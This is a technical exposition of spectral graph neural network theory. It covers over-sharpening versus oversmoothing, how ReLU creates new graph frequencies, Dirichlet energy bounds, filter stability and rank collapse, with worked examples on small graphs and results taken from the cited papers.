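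In a deep network, the component with the largest growth factor wins. Positive eigenvalues produce a factor of at most 1 + τμ_max, at frequency 0. For small steps, negative eigenvalues produce at most 1 + τ|μ_min|(λ_max − 1), at the graph's highest frequency λ_max. High frequencies therefore dominate if

|μ_min|(λ_max − 1) > μ_max

and low frequencies dominate if the inequality is reversed. "Dominate" means here that the average frequency approaches λ_max or 0 as layers are added. Di Giovanni and colleagues call the high-frequency case over-sharpening, the opposite of oversmoothing. Since λ_max is below 2 on any connected graph that is not bipartite, the negative eigenvalue has to be larger in magnitude than the positive one. If λ_max is 1.5, it has to be more than twice as large.

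The high-frequency case also requires |μ_min| < 2/(τ(2 − λ_max)), a bound that equals 4 when λ_max = 1.5 and τ = 1. Beyond this bound, the factor at frequency 0, which is 1 − τ|μ_min|, is so negative that its magnitude exceeds that of the factor at λ_max. The lowest frequency then dominates again, and its component changes sign at every layer.

The skip connection is essential to this result. Without it, the factor is τμ(1 − λ), so μ scales all frequencies equally. On a connected non-bipartite graph, |1 − λ| is largest at frequency 0, so for any symmetric W, low frequencies dominate for almost every input.

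Exact cancellation between channels is one of the exceptions covered by "almost", but a small change in the input breaks it. The symmetric matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) removes the slow cosine from the two-channel example on the ring, where the cosine's coefficients are (1, 1). If they are (1, 1.01), a remnant of 0.005 survives. Each GCN step then enlarges this remnant 2.4-fold relative to the alternating signal, and after seven layers the cosine is the larger of the two. Later weights cannot separate the two signals, because both now appear in the two channels in the same proportion.

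A skip connection alone is not enough to make high frequencies dominate. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that they never do in linearised versions of three models based on diffusion equations. In PDE-GCN_D, the weight matrix has the form KᵀK, which has no negative eigenvalues. CGNN applies its weights to each node's own features, not to the aggregated ones, so the weights raise or lower all frequencies equally. GRAND averages over neighbours without mixing channels.

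The theorem assumes that every layer uses the same symmetric W and that no non-linear function acts between layers. For layers with ReLU, Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that the same energy still decreases in continuous time. The interpretation as attraction and repulsion therefore still holds, but the proof does not establish which frequency dominates.

### What trained networks learn

Di Giovanni and colleagues compared a standard GCN with two networks that have skip connections and symmetric weights, one without a non-linear function between layers and one with. The accuracies, in percent, include:

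| Dataset | Homophily | GCN | Skip, linear layers | Skip, non-linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.11 | 60.8 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.5 |

The gains are largest on the heterophilic datasets. On Squirrel and Chameleon the linear layers do as well as the non-linear ones, so the non-linearity between layers does not explain the improvement there. But the networks are not linear end to end, because they typically have a perceptron before the first graph layer and another after the last. A skip connection also carries each node's own features past the aggregation, which could help even if W had no negative eigenvalues.

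The trained weights are more direct evidence. For the network with linear layers, Di Giovanni and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest positive eigenvalue to the largest negative one in magnitude. They also compared the average frequency of the features after the last layer with that before the first:

| | Squirrel | Chameleon | Pubmed | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_max / \|μ_min\| | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.43 | 9.58 |
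| Average frequency, after / before | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Negative eigenvalues were stronger on the two heterophilic datasets and positive ones on the two homophilic datasets, as the theory predicts. The networks still smoothed the features on all four datasets, lowering their average frequency, though much less on Squirrel than on Cora.

Very deep networks produced rougher outputs on two of nine datasets, where the average frequency after training approached its maximum. On the other seven, it approached zero. These runs tested only the limiting behaviour, and accuracy suffers in both limits.

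On an artificial complete bipartite graph, where every node is linked to all nodes of the other class, the network with skip connections over-sharpened and the standard GCN oversmoothed. Di Giovanni and colleagues attribute the oversmoothing to the GCN's lack of a skip connection, but their theorem excludes bipartite graphs. The GCN's self-loops are a more likely explanation, because without them aggregation would keep the highest frequency at full strength.

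### A separate weight matrix for each frequency

A GCN layer applies the same W at every frequency, and only the factor g(λ) differs. Roth and Liebig (2025), in *What Can We Learn From MIMO Graph Convolutions?*, lift this restriction ("MIMO" stands for multiple inputs and multiple outputs). Their multi-channel graph convolution is

Y = Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ X W_k

The row x̂_k = u_kᵀX contains the coefficients for eigenvector u_k. The matrix W_k mixes the channels of this row, so ŷ_k = x̂_kW_k. A GCN without its non-linear function is the special case where W_k = g(λ_k)W for all k.

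For example, if the input on the ring is the single channel low + high, the convolution with W_low = (1, 0) and W_high = (0, 1) puts the slow cosine in one output channel and the alternating signal in the other. In a GCN layer, both output channels would be multiples of the same signal.

Roth and Liebig prove that this convolution can produce any output if all coefficients of the input are non-zero. A weaker condition is enough. If each row x̂_k has at least one non-zero entry, W_k = x̂_kᵀŷ_k/|x̂_k|² gives the desired row ŷ_k. If the whole row is zero, x̂_kW_k is zero for every W_k, so even this flexible layer cannot create a component that is missing from the input.

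The full convolution is impractical. With 64 input and 64 output channels, it would need 2,708 matrices on Cora, with about 11 million weights in total, and the layer could not be used on another graph. On the ring, it could also apply different matrices to the cosine and the sine at the same frequency, so the output would depend on an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors.

Roth and Liebig therefore approximate it by a sum of a few terms S_jXW_j, where each S_j connects only neighbours. Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, argues that several aggregation matrices are necessary. With only one, each layer amplifies the same components in all channels. Over many layers, this can contribute to rank collapse, in which the channels become nearly multiples of one another.

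The layer X + SXW has two aggregation matrices, I and S. Counting terms can be misleading, since X − SX also has two terms but equals (I − S)X, which has one. Navuluru and colleagues show that although the same linear layer can be written with different numbers of terms, the smallest possible number is a fixed property of the layer.

To test the approximation, Roth and Liebig trained single layers to turn random features into random targets on a graph of 16 nodes, with 16 input and 16 output channels. Their layer reached a mean squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.08 for GIN, 0.12 for the attention model GATv2, 0.49 for ACM (which uses two aggregation matrices, S and L) and 0.68 for FAGCN.

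This experiment does not show that the other layers lacked the necessary filters. A random 16 × 16 feature matrix X is almost certainly invertible, and S + L = I, so ACM as Roth and Liebig describe it could match the target Y exactly by setting both weight matrices to X⁻¹Y. Its error must come from training or from details of the implementation. Roth and Liebig's own layer also computes its edge weights with non-linear functions, so linear filtering alone does not explain its success.

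On six heterophilic datasets, their layer had the highest accuracy, by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. But more flexibility can also reduce accuracy. Wang and Zhang compared two versions of their linear model JacobiConv, one with a separate polynomial filter for each output channel and one with a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. The second version did worse on nine of ten datasets, including Chameleon, where it scored 64.8% and the first version scored 74.2%. They think the extra parameters made the model generalise less well.

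### What a bias adds

Most layers also have a bias, which adds the same learned number to a given channel at every node. Wang and Zhang point out that this is equivalent to giving every node an extra feature with the value 1. A linear GNN can therefore include a bias, but the bias can introduce frequencies that the original features lack.

If all nodes have the same degree, the bias affects only frequency 0. On other graphs, the constant signal spreads over several frequencies. The three-node path has the following eigenvectors:

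| Graph frequency | Eigenvector (before scaling to length 1) | Share of the constant signal's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, √2, 1) | 97.1% |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 0% |
| 2 | (1, −√2, 1) | 2.9% |

A bias can add frequency 2 here even if the original features lack it. It cannot add frequency 1, because the bias adds a constant signal, which has equal values at the two ends of the path, while the eigenvector for frequency 1 has opposite values there.

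Wang and Zhang prove the general point with a graph that contains two isolated nodes. The signal with values 1 and −1 on these nodes and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector, and its inner product with the constant signal is zero. If the features lack this component, no choice of weights and bias can add it. The two isolated nodes share a frequency, and the constant signal has energy at that frequency, but in a different eigenvector. This complication does not arise for the path, because its three frequencies are distinct.

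A bias supplies only some frequencies, and it supplies them in fixed proportions. On the path graph, the constant signal has 34 times as much energy at frequency 0 as at frequency 2, and changing the bias scales both by the same factor.

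## How non-linear functions create new frequencies

A bias always adds the same signal, but the frequencies that a pointwise non-linearity creates depend on its input. The function σ acts on node values, so its effect on frequencies takes three steps, which Wang and Zhang write as

x̂ → Uᵀσ(Ux̂)

Multiplying by U adds up the eigenvectors to recover the signal, σ changes the value at each node, and Uᵀ splits the result into frequencies again. Each output coefficient generally depends on all the input coefficients, so no frequency response can describe this operation.

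### Pairs of frequencies

The function σ(x) = x² shows exactly how the mixing works. If x = Σ x̂_j u_j, squaring the value at each node multiplies every eigenvector in the sum by every other. The output coefficient for eigenvector i is then

ŷ_i = Σ_j Σ_k c_ijk x̂_j x̂_k, with c_ijk = Σ_v u_i(v) u_j(v) u_k(v)

Here v runs over the nodes. Each pair of input components j and k contributes to output i in proportion to c_ijk, a sum of products of three eigenvectors. In a linear filter, only x̂_i contributes to ŷ_i.

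On the ring, most of these sums are zero, because the product of two waves is itself a sum of two waves:

cos a cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

Multiplying waves with j and k cycles therefore gives waves with j + k and j − k cycles. The slow cosine has one cycle, so its square has components with zero and two cycles. Two thirds of the output energy lies at frequency 0 and one third at frequency 1, with none left at the original frequency of 0.293. Multiplying the slow cosine by the alternating signal, which has four cycles, gives waves with three and five cycles. These two waves have identical values on eight nodes, so all the energy of the product lies at frequency 1.707.

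Irregular graphs have no such simple rule. On the three-node path, the signal (1, √2, 1) has all its energy at frequency 0, but squaring each entry gives (1, 2, 1), which has 2.9% of its energy at frequency 2.

Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, extend this reasoning to ReLU for ordinary signals in time. They write

ReLU(x) = (x + √(x²))/2

and expand the square root as a power series in x². The output contains the original frequencies, sums and differences of their multiples, and a constant component. The terms of the series shrink quickly, so the highest new frequencies are weak.

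### ReLU on the ring

Since √(x²) = |x|, ReLU passes half of the input unchanged and adds half of its absolute value. Only |x| can contribute new frequencies. For the slow cosine, |x| repeats every four nodes, so it can contain only waves with zero, two or four cycles. The output energy is distributed as follows:

| Graph frequency | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 1.707 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of the slow cosine | 36.4% | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 1.1% |
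| ReLU of the alternating signal | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

ReLU has no effect on a signal that is positive at every node, such as the slow cosine plus 2. The first ReLU leaves no negative values, so applying it twice in a row has the same effect as applying it once. Kechris and colleagues point out that later layers create further frequencies only because the linear operations in between make some values negative again.

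Those linear operations also determine how much of the new energy remains. Kechris and colleagues compare two networks of alternating convolutions and ReLUs. In one, each convolution takes differences between successive values, and the output eventually fills the whole spectrum. In the other, each convolution is a moving average, which repeatedly removes the high frequencies that ReLU adds.

A GCN resembles the second network. After ReLU, 13.6% of the slow cosine's energy lies above its original frequency. The next GCN aggregation reduces this share to 2.1%.

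### From the slow cosine to the alternating signal

A linear GNN cannot turn the slow cosine into the alternating signal, but a two-layer GCN with ReLU can.

The slow cosine takes only five values: 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1. The alternating signal has the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the corresponding nodes. A zigzag function that passes through these five points therefore turns one signal into the other, and four ReLUs are enough to build it:

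f(x) = 1 − 6.83 ReLU(x + 1) + 9.66 ReLU(x + 0.71) − 5.66 ReLU(x) + 9.66 ReLU(x − 0.71)

The function f doesn't use the edges, but the GCN's weights and final bias can compensate for its two aggregation steps. The first step multiplies the slow cosine by 0.805, so the first weights must include a factor of 1/0.805. The second multiplies the alternating signal by −1/3 and leaves constants unchanged, so the four output weights must be multiplied by −3 and the final bias must be −3. The output is then exactly the alternating signal.

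This construction proves that a GCN with low-pass aggregation can produce non-smooth outputs. It does not show that training would find these weights. The function f also has a slope of up to 6.8, so an error of 0.1 in its input can cause an error of almost 0.7 in its output.

A GNN with non-linear functions still cannot produce every signal. Nodes 1 and 7 have the same value in the slow cosine and the same surroundings, so every layer gives them equal outputs. A constant input on the ring stays constant for the same reason. Wang and Zhang describe the general limit using the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. If the test always gives two nodes the same label, a GNN of this kind gives them the same output, with or without non-linear functions.

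Wang and Zhang also question whether networks need to create frequencies. They prove that a linear GNN with a flexible enough filter can produce any single-channel output if the features contain every frequency and no frequency has more than one eigenvector. Their benchmark datasets meet the first condition and nearly meet the second, with less than 1% of eigenvalues repeated on average. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the filter can amplify a frequency, so recovering a very faint one may also amplify noise.

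### Why ReLU cannot raise the Dirichlet energy

ReLU can create high frequencies but never raises the Dirichlet energy. Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, prove this edge by edge. For an edge between nodes u and v, let a and b be the two node values and let c₁ = 1/√d_u and c₂ = 1/√d_v. The edge contributes (c₁a − c₂b)² to the Dirichlet energy. The proof is one line:

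|c₁a − c₂b| ≥ |σ(c₁a) − σ(c₂b)| = |c₁σ(a) − c₂σ(b)|

The inequality holds because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The equality requires that σ(cx) = cσ(x) for every positive c, which is true of ReLU because scaling a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign. Squaring both ends and summing over all edges completes the proof. Cai and Wang use the Laplacian with self-loops, where d + 1 replaces d, but the argument is the same.

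The scaling condition matters because the normalised Laplacian divides each value by the square root of the degree. Tanh never increases differences either, but it violates the scaling condition. On the three-node path, tanh turns the signal (1, √2, 1) into about (0.76, 0.89, 0.76), which raises the Dirichlet energy from 0 to 0.036. If all nodes have the same degree, as on the ring, c₁ equals c₂ and the scaling condition is unnecessary, so the result also holds for tanh.

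Only functions that are linear on each side of zero satisfy the scaling condition. They include the absolute value and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero.

The result is compatible with frequency creation because the Dirichlet energy is a sum over all frequencies, Σ λ_i x̂_i². A new component can appear at a high frequency as long as the sum doesn't grow. For the slow cosine, the terms of the sum are:

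| Graph frequency | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 1.707 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0 | 1.172 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.172 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.586 |

The total halves, yet half of what remains comes from frequencies that were absent before.

The inequality also limits the energy ReLU can create at a frequency λ to the input's Dirichlet energy divided by λ, because no single term can exceed that Dirichlet energy. For the slow cosine, the limit at frequency 2 is 0.586 and the actual energy is 0.021. ReLU alone can therefore create only weak high frequencies from a very smooth signal.

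Weights, however, can increase the Dirichlet energy. In the construction above, the large weights raise it from 1.17 to 16. Cai and Wang prove that a weight matrix can multiply the energy by at most the square of its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They combine this bound with the ReLU inequality to study how the energy decays over many layers.

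### Whether ReLU makes a signal smoother

Because ReLU reduces the squared length as well as the Dirichlet energy, the average frequency can fall, rise or stay the same:

| Signal on the ring | Dirichlet energy before | After | Average frequency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cosine | 1.172 | 0.586 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Slow cosine, moved by half a node | 1.172 | 0.439 | 0.293 | 0.220 |
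| Alternating signal | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow cosine minus 0.8 | 1.172 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 1 |

The slow cosine keeps its average frequency because it is zero at nodes 2 and 6, so no edge joins a positive node to a negative one. The positive and negative parts each account for half of the squared length and half of the Dirichlet energy, and ReLU removes the negative part. Shifting the wave by half a node (x_i = cos(2π(i + ½)/8)) creates two edges between positive and negative nodes. ReLU then removes more than half of the Dirichlet energy but still only half of the squared length, so the average frequency falls.

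In the last row, only node 0 is still positive after the subtraction, with a value of 0.2. ReLU reduces the Dirichlet energy by a factor of 29 and the squared length by a factor of 228. The output is a single spike, which has energy at all five frequencies.

Cai and Wang acknowledge that their theorem concerns the Dirichlet energy, not the average frequency, which they call the real smoothness. They leave open how the average frequency behaves in deep networks. *Learning to Control the Smoothness of Graph Convolutional Network Features* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2024) studies a related question with a different measure. For a connected graph, the paper's normalised smoothness s is the length of the signal's component at frequency 0 divided by the length of the whole signal, so s² is the share of the signal's energy at frequency 0.

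They prove that ReLU can raise, lower or preserve s. The outcome depends on how much of the zero-frequency eigenvector the input contains, so they subtract a multiple α of this eigenvector from the input and vary α. The smallest share of energy at frequency 0 that ReLU's output can then have is

s²_min = (total degree of the nodes with the largest value) / (total degree of all nodes)

The degrees include self-loops, and "largest" refers to values divided by the square root of the degree. For the slow cosine, one of eight nodes has the largest value, so the minimum is 1/8, which is the share for the single spike. A sufficiently negative α makes every value positive and brings s as close to 1 as desired. With leaky ReLU, s can fall to 0 because the output can still have negative values.

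Wang and colleagues also prove that ReLU never increases the energy outside frequency 0. Let z be the input and h the output. At every node, either h = 0 or h = z, so the inner product of h and h − z is zero. Both h and h − z are non-negative everywhere, and the zero-frequency eigenvector has only positive entries, so the contribution of frequency 0 to this inner product cannot be negative. The contribution of the other frequencies therefore cannot be positive:

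|h⊥|² ≤ h⊥ · z⊥ ≤ |h⊥| |z⊥|

Here h⊥ and z⊥ are the parts of h and z outside frequency 0. Therefore |h⊥| ≤ |z⊥|, so ReLU can lower s only by shrinking the zero-frequency component more than the rest, as it does when it produces the spike.

The measure s does not depend on how energy is distributed among the nonzero frequencies. The slow cosine and the alternating signal both have s = 0, although one is smooth and the other is as rough as possible. ReLU raises s for the slow cosine from 0 to 0.60, while the average frequency stays at 0.293. The theorem therefore shows that ReLU can change the balance between frequency 0 and all other frequencies, but it doesn't resolve Cai and Wang's question about the average frequency.

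Wang and colleagues use their result to build a network that adds a learned multiple of the zero-frequency eigenvector to each channel before ReLU. In a two-layer GCN, this raised accuracy on Cora from 81.1% to 82.9% and on Pubmed from 79.0% to 79.8%, but lowered it on Citeseer from 70.3% to 69.9%. The gains were much larger in some deep networks. On a regular graph, the added term is the same at every node, so it works like a bias that the network computes from the features. An ordinary bias provides some of the same control.

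### Stable filters and high frequencies

Frequency creation may also explain why GNNs often outperform linear filters. The idea comes from Mallat's scattering transform, a network for sounds and images that alternates non-linear functions with fixed wavelet filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) explains that wavelet filters on their own are stable under small deformations of the signal only if their responses are flat at high frequencies, which means they cannot tell those frequencies apart. The non-linear function moves some of the high-frequency energy to low frequencies, where stable filters can separate it.

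On a graph, the deformation is a change in the edges, which happens, for instance, when the graph is estimated from data. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro allow any symmetric matrix that represents the graph, such as the unnormalised Laplacian, so the eigenvalues can be much larger than 2.

The simplest case comes from Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2019), in *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations*. Suppose all edge weights grow by a small fraction ε. Every eigenvalue λ then becomes (1 + ε)λ, and the eigenvectors stay the same. The filter's factor changes by

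g((1 + ε)λ) − g(λ) ≈ ελg′(λ)

The same relative error therefore has a greater effect at high frequencies. To keep the change below Cε at every frequency, the response must satisfy |λg′(λ)| ≤ C. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna call filters that meet this condition integral Lipschitz filters. These filters can vary sharply near frequency 0 but must be nearly flat at large eigenvalues.

Suppose a filter has to pass the eigenvalue 10 and block 9.9. Its response has to change by 1 between these two values, which requires a C of about 100. If all edge weights grow by 1%, 9.9 becomes 9.999 and the filter lets it through. A filter that separates 0.2 from 0.1 has to change just as steeply, but a C of about 1.5 is enough, and a 1% error moves 0.1 only to 0.101.

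Gama and colleagues extend the bound to other small relative changes in the graph. For an input of length 1, the filter's output changes by at most about

2C(1 + δ√N)ε

Here N is the number of nodes, and δ (at most 8) measures how much the eigenvectors of the graph matrix differ from those of the error. Renumbering the nodes does not count as a change.

A GNN keeps this stability if its non-linear function never increases the difference between two numbers. If each filter's output changes by at most Δε, the output of a GNN with L layers and F channels per hidden layer changes by at most about ΔLF^(L−1)ε. With 64 channels, this bound is 128Δε for two layers and 12,288Δε for three, so the worst-case guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

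If the input is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, ReLU spreads its energy across the spectrum. A stable filter in the next layer can then separate the part that arrives at low frequencies. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks*, call this a demodulating effect.

In an example with time signals, Kechris and colleagues pass a cosine through a filter and average the output. Without ReLU, the average is zero for every frequency except 0, but with ReLU it is proportional to the strength of the filter's response at the cosine's frequency. A single untrained filter two samples long was enough to distinguish waves of around 3, 5 and 10 hertz.

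However, only part of the information moves to low frequencies. On the ring, ReLU turns the alternating signal into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and its negative into 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The two outputs have the same component at frequency 0 and differ only in the sign of the component at frequency 2. If a filter keeps only low frequencies, its output can show that the input was rough but not which nodes were positive. The stability theorems do not guarantee that low frequencies retain the information a task needs.

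The conflict between stability and separation is also milder for the normalised Laplacian. Multiplying all edge weights by the same factor leaves this matrix unchanged, because the node degrees scale by the same factor. Uneven changes to the weights can move its eigenvalues, but no eigenvalue can exceed 2. The condition |λg′(λ)| ≤ C therefore still allows a slope of C/2 at the highest frequency. On a regular graph, the GCN's straight-line response meets the condition with a C below 2.

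Training does not guarantee stable filters either. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna therefore add a penalty on the largest value of |λg′(λ)| to the training objective. If the penalty is too strong, training tends to set all filter coefficients to zero, which makes the filters stable but useless.

Ruiz and colleagues compared linear filters with GNNs on film ratings by 943 users, using a graph that links similar films. They measured the root mean square error on the six most-rated films, on a scale of 1 to 5:

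| Model | Channels | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear graph filter | 64 | 384 | 1.054 |
| One-layer GNN with ReLU | 64 | 384 | 1.050 |
| Two-layer GNN with ReLU | 64 and 32 | about 10,000 | 0.964 |

The one-layer network has no later graph filter that can use the new low frequencies, so its tiny gain fits the argument. But the two-layer network's improvement may come from its extra parameters. It has about 26 times as many as the linear filter, and Ruiz and colleagues did not test a linear model of the same size. Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi later used node-variant filters, which are linear but also create frequencies, to study frequency creation separately from non-linearity.

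### Non-linearity without new frequencies

Two signals with the same amount of energy at each frequency can have different energy distributions after ReLU. This happens with the slow cosine and its copy moved by half a node. After ReLU, 1.1% of the cosine's energy is at frequency 2, while the moved copy has no energy there.

*Equivariant Machine Learning on Graphs with Nonlinear Spectral Filters* (Lin, Talmon and Levie, 2024) describes the creation of new frequencies as a broken symmetry. It defines a graph functional shift as a linear operation that preserves lengths and gives the same result whether applied before or after the Laplacian. Such a shift can rotate the components within one frequency but moves no energy between frequencies. For example, it can move a wave on the ring by half a node. Linear filters respect this symmetry because shifting a signal before or after the filter gives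 the same result.

Lin and colleagues prove that activation functions break equivariance to functional shifts, using a signal made of two waves on a circle of 100 nodes. They choose a functional shift that moves these two waves by five nodes and leaves all other frequencies in place. If the shift comes before ReLU, it acts on the signal like an ordinary shift, so the whole output moves by five nodes. If it comes after ReLU, it doesn't move the new frequencies that ReLU has created, so the two results differ.

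Lin and colleagues also write that activation functions preserve the symmetry on a regular grid. This is true for shifts by whole nodes, which only move the values to other nodes, but their example shows that it is false for functional shifts in general.

Their alternative is a non-linear spectral filter. It divides the spectrum into bands, measures how much of the signal lies in each, and uses a perceptron to compute the filter's factors from these measurements. For a single channel, the filter has the form

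y = Σ_j ψ_j(|P₁x|, |P₂x|, …) P_jx

The matrix P_j extracts the part of the signal in band j, |P_jx| is the length of that part, and ψ_j is the factor the perceptron assigns to it. On the ring, for example, such a filter could amplify the alternating signal only when the slow cosine is also strong, which no linear filter can do. A functional shift changes none of the lengths and commutes with every P_j, so the filter is equivariant to these shifts.

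This filter is non-linear but cannot fill an empty band, because if P_jx is zero, multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. It cannot turn the slow cosine into the alternating signal if the two lie in different bands. So a non-linear function does not necessarily create new frequencies, although ReLU does.

Lin and colleagues prove that their filters can approximate any continuous function that respects the symmetry, but in their measure, the distance between two signals is zero if they have the same length in every band. By this measure, the slow cosine is the same signal wherever it starts on the ring. The result is therefore weaker than a proof that the filters can produce any output at each node.

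In their experiments, the non-linear spectral filters were more accurate than both the GCN and Wang and Zhang's linear model JacobiConv on all six datasets. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | GCN | JacobiConv | Non-linear spectral filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.9 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Citeseer | 70.7 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Pubmed | 80.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Chameleon | 43.6 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
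| Squirrel | 33.3 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Actor | 27.6 | 34.6 | 35.1 |

The margins over the best competing models were smaller. On Squirrel, Specformer reached 38.2%, and on Pubmed and Actor, APPNP did slightly better than the non-linear spectral filters. Chameleon and Squirrel contain duplicate nodes, which can appear in both the training and the test data. With the duplicates removed and more training data, Lin and colleagues' model reached 42.5% on Chameleon and 42.7% on Squirrel, compared with 40.9% and 39.5% for the GCN.

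These results suggest that a spectral filter can benefit from non-linearity without creating new frequencies itself. But the complete model also applies a perceptron to each node after the filter. If this perceptron contains an activation function, it can create new frequencies and break the symmetry again, so the accuracies cannot show whether the model needed new frequencies.

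## Whether repeated aggregation dominates in deep networks

ReLU can create high frequencies, but in a deep GCN the next aggregation step weakens them again. The strongest case that aggregation dominates comes from theorems that cover the combined effect of aggregation and the non-linear function over many layers.

### Collapse theorems that include ReLU

Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, measure the distance d(X) from the feature matrix X to the nearest matrix with energy only at frequency 0. On a connected graph, such a matrix distinguishes nodes only by their degree. For a GCN layer without a bias, they prove that

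d(ReLU(SXW)) ≤ sρ d(X)

Here s is the largest singular value of W, and ρ is the largest magnitude of S's response at frequencies above 0. On the ring, ρ is 0.805, the factor for the slow cosine.

The bound holds because aggregation multiplies every component above frequency 0 by at most ρ, W stretches the features by at most s, and ReLU, as shown earlier, never increases the energy outside frequency 0. If sρ is below 1 in every layer, the distance shrinks exponentially with depth for any input.

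Cai and Wang combine their inequalities for ReLU and W with a similar one for S, and find that a layer multiplies the Dirichlet energy by at most s²ρ². However, they set ρ to 1 − λ̃, where λ̃ is the smallest non-zero frequency, and this value is too small on some graphs. One example is a graph with two groups of three nodes, where each node is linked to every node in the other group. The formula gives ρ = 0.25, but a GCN step multiplies the signal that is +1 on one group and −1 on the other by −0.5. Oono and Suzuki's definition of ρ avoids this error.

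Both theorems severely restrict the size of the weights, but not the input or how training sets the weights. If s is below 1, all features shrink to zero, including the component at frequency 0, so the result is informative only when s is between 1 and 1/ρ. This range is 1 to 1.24 on the ring, but only 1 to 1.0036 on Cora.

Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora, which raised the upper limit to 1.11, and trained GCNs on the denser graph. The largest singular values of a three-layer network stayed above the limit throughout training. Networks with singular values above the limit, which the guarantee of collapse does not cover, also performed better than those below it in almost all configurations.

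### Absolute and relative smoothness

A network outside the range of these theorems can still become smoother. Suppose a GCN on the ring has one channel and a weight of 1.3 in every layer. The component at frequency 0.293 grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.805 = 1.046 per layer, so the bound predicts no collapse. But the component at frequency 0 grows by 1.3 per layer. If the input is the slow cosine plus 1, the two components develop as follows:

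| | Input | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the constant component | 1 | 13.8 |
| Size of the slow cosine | 1 | 1.57 |
| Cosine relative to constant | 100% | 11% |
| Dirichlet energy | 1.17 | 2.89 |
| Average frequency | 0.098 | 0.002 |

The differences between nodes have grown in absolute terms but have become small compared with the features themselves. No value in this example is ever negative, so ReLU does not change the result.

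ReLU can even increase the share of low frequencies. If the input is the slow cosine alone, a linear network keeps the average frequency at 0.293 at any depth. With ReLU, the first layer creates a component at frequency 0, which later aggregation steps strengthen relative to the others. After ten layers, 97% of the energy is at frequency 0.

Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, found the same confusion of size and smoothness in experiments on Cora. They tracked the Dirichlet energy and the squared length of the features in three common architectures with random weights. Both quantities fell to zero together, but neither fell to zero when Roth and Liebig doubled the weights. The Dirichlet energy mainly measured the size of the features, so they recommend the average frequency instead.

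A separate dispute concerns the choice of Laplacian. A widely used definition requires a measure of oversmoothing to be zero exactly when all nodes have identical features. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, point out that the energy based on the normalised Laplacian L violates this rule unless all degrees are equal. The three-node path shows the difference:

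| Signal | Energy from D − A | Energy from L |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.17 |
| (1, √2, 1) | 0.34 | 0 |

Bison and Sperduti consider the definition too strict, because a GCN converges to a signal that depends on the degrees. They argue that the measure should match the aggregation matrix. Otherwise, the energy may fall only because the features are shrinking towards zero. Even an energy that matches the matrix depends on the size of the features.

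*Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) also objects that the Dirichlet energy captures only first-order differences. It proposes a broader family of measures and links the rate of smoothing to the Laplacian's first non-zero eigenvalue. This agrees with the ring, where the slowest wave disappears last.

### Rank collapse

Without non-linear functions, K layers turn the row of coefficients x̂_λ at frequency λ into

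g(λ)^K x̂_λ W₁W₂…W_K

The same product of weight matrices applies to every frequency, so it can favour a high frequency only by shrinking the coefficients at frequency 0 much more than the others. Roth and Liebig argue that this becomes exponentially unlikely with depth, and conclude that for almost all weights the frequency with the largest |g(λ)| dominates.

This would make the aggregation matrix dominant, but the frequencies that survive would not necessarily be low. If the aggregation matrix were the Laplacian L, the highest frequency would survive. In either case, if only one eigenvector has the largest factor, rank collapse follows, and sixty-four channels contain little more information than one. Roth and Liebig consider rank collapse the underlying problem and oversmoothing a special case of it.

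Roth and Liebig's result does not contradict the finding of Di Giovanni and colleagues that negative eigenvalues of W can make high frequencies dominate. The proof covers only layers with a single aggregation matrix. Di Giovanni and colleagues' finding requires a skip connection, and the resulting layer, X + SXW, has two aggregation matrices, the identity and S. Roth and Liebig propose such sums as the remedy for rank collapse.

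Their argument also treats the weights as random, but training can search for unusual weights, such as ones that exactly cancel the low frequencies. This cancellation is fragile, however.

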